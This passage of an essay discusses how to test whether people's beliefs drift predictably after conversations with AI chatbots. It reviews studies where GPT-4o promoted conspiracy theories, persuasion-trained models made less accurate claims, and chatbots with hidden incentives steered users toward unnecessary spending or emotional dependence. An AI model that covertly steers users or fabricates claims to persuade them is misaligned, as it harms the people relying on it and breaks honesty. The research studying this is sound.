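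The pushes still do harm, as the brokerage's did. If people start at 50% on a false theory, half go to 62% and half to 38%, which raises their average squared error from 0.25 to 0.264. If the two effects are equal, the AI's instructions, not the evidence, determine whether a person ends up closer to the truth.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This fits Little's third explanation, in which messages persuade because nobody can fake good news. It also means that the equal effects arose partly because the AI could make things up. But accuracy is only a partial safeguard, because one-sided facts were enough to make opinions more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

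Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar tension on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that increased persuasion most tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The researchers could measure how far people's views moved toward each model's position because they knew what that position was, whereas someone studying ordinary chatbot conversations would have to guess it.

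Another way to judge such drift is to compare it with what people conclude after careful study. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Luke Hewitt and colleagues that did this with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. The standard was deliberative polling, in which citizens learn about an issue and discuss it before answering. The models tended to change people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation had. That makes the drift look more like learning, but the comparison requires something like a set of correct answers, which the drift test was meant to do without.

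### Hidden incentives

Shen and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to the worry about manipulative chatbots. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or how to cope with loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden incentive that could harm them, such as encouraging unnecessary spending or emotional dependence. For a second group, the hidden incentive was benign, such as pointing out cheaper options. For a third, the chatbot had no hidden incentive. In each group, the chatbot had access to a profile of the user for some participants but not others.

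Participants rated a statement connected with the incentive from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. People who asked about investing, for example, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Belief rose by an average of 3.3 points across all conversations, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the conversations are independent, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

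The 3.3-point figure is hard to interpret because it pools incentives that pull in opposite directions. A harmful incentive would usually make the chatbot argue for the statement, and a benign one would make it argue against it. If the three groups were equally large, the average would be 3.3 whether their changes were +12, −7 and +5 or +3.3 in every group. The first pattern would suggest strong steering, while the second might only reflect a tendency to agree with statements after discussing them.

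Shen and colleagues also tested whether software for detecting manipulative language could predict how much people's beliefs changed. Of the scores from the four published methods they tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). So searching for manipulative wording can't replace measuring beliefs, which is consistent with Akbulut and colleagues' finding about manipulative tactics.

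Language models did better when asked to forecast the second rating from the first rating, the statement and the transcript. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. But the models had read the conversation, which people hadn't yet had when they gave their first rating, so these correlations don't show that beliefs moved predictably in the sense that the martingale property rules out.

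### Learning how good an AI is

Biswas and colleagues tested Bayesian updating most directly, in an experiment with a simulated AI, although they measured beliefs about the AI itself. Each participant did ten rounds of each of three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

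Before each task, participants also estimated how likely the AI would be to get the following question right if its next answer was correct, and how likely if it was wrong. Someone who put the AI's chances at 60% might say they would go up to 70% after a correct answer and down to 45% after a wrong one. The researchers used these estimates to work out how firmly each person held their prior, and so how far Bayes' rule required them to move. By this standard, people moved only about half as far as they should have.

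Such caution doesn't necessarily break the martingale property. For the person at 60%, the Bayesian steps balance, since 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6. If the person takes only half of each step, they go to 65% or 52.5%, and the average is

$$0.6 \times 65\% + 0.4 \times 52.5\% = 60\%$$

Halving both steps leaves the average unchanged. Their updating is not Bayesian by the researchers' standard, but a test for drift on this step would not detect that. Giving each signal half its weight in Bayes' rule, as one of Augenblick and Rabin's biased people does, is different because it shrinks the two steps by different proportions.

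People's initial estimates of the AI's accuracy also varied widely. Estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Two users of the same chatbot may therefore assume different things about its replies before reading any, and the beliefs of one may drift when the other's don't.

### Data for a direct test

Shen and colleagues used their ratings to score language models' forecasts, and Biswas and colleagues used theirs to measure how fast people learn. Both datasets would also allow a test of the martingale property. The ratings of political attitudes would too, although the reservations about values apply to them.

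In the hidden-incentive experiment, a researcher could regress the change in belief on the prior within each group. The updates have a standard deviation of 22 points. If the priors have a standard deviation of 25 points, the pooled slope across 1,035 conversations would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the researcher could reliably detect a slope of about 0.08. Separate slopes for three equal groups would be less precise, and a difference between two of them would have to be about 0.19 to be reliably detected. Mean drift is probably the better measure, because these chatbots were steering users toward fixed conclusions. The group without a hidden incentive would show how far people's beliefs move in an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o.

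Noise alone could produce a negative slope, and the correction by Akke and colleagues can't be used with only two ratings per person. But noise should affect every group about equally, so a difference between the groups' slopes would be more trustworthy than any one slope.

The forecasting exercise suggests another test. A researcher could give a language model the statement and the first rating, but not the transcript, and ask it to predict the change in rating. If it still succeeded, the change would have been predictable from the users' starting beliefs. Comparing the model's success across the groups would help to separate the effect of the hidden incentives from noise and badly calibrated priors.

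The data from Biswas and colleagues have the opposite strengths. There are enough ratings per person to correct for noise, but everyone faced the same three levels of accuracy. Average drift would therefore mainly reveal whether people had expected too much or too little of the AI on each task. The imagined futures avoid this problem, because they show what the participants themselves expected. If $b$ is a person's prior and $b_+$ and $b_-$ are the two imagined posteriors, a coherent person who treats successive answers alike should satisfy

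$$b = b \times b_+ + (1-b) \times b_-$$

Someone at 60% who imagines going to 65% or 40% expects to end up at 55% on average, so they should already have lowered their estimate. Researchers can check for this inconsistency without knowing how accurate the AI is. The original analysis excluded some answers as too incoherent, and its strictest version used only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Some answers were excluded because they moved the wrong way, as when someone says that a correct answer would lower their trust in the AI. A test of coherence would have to include those people.
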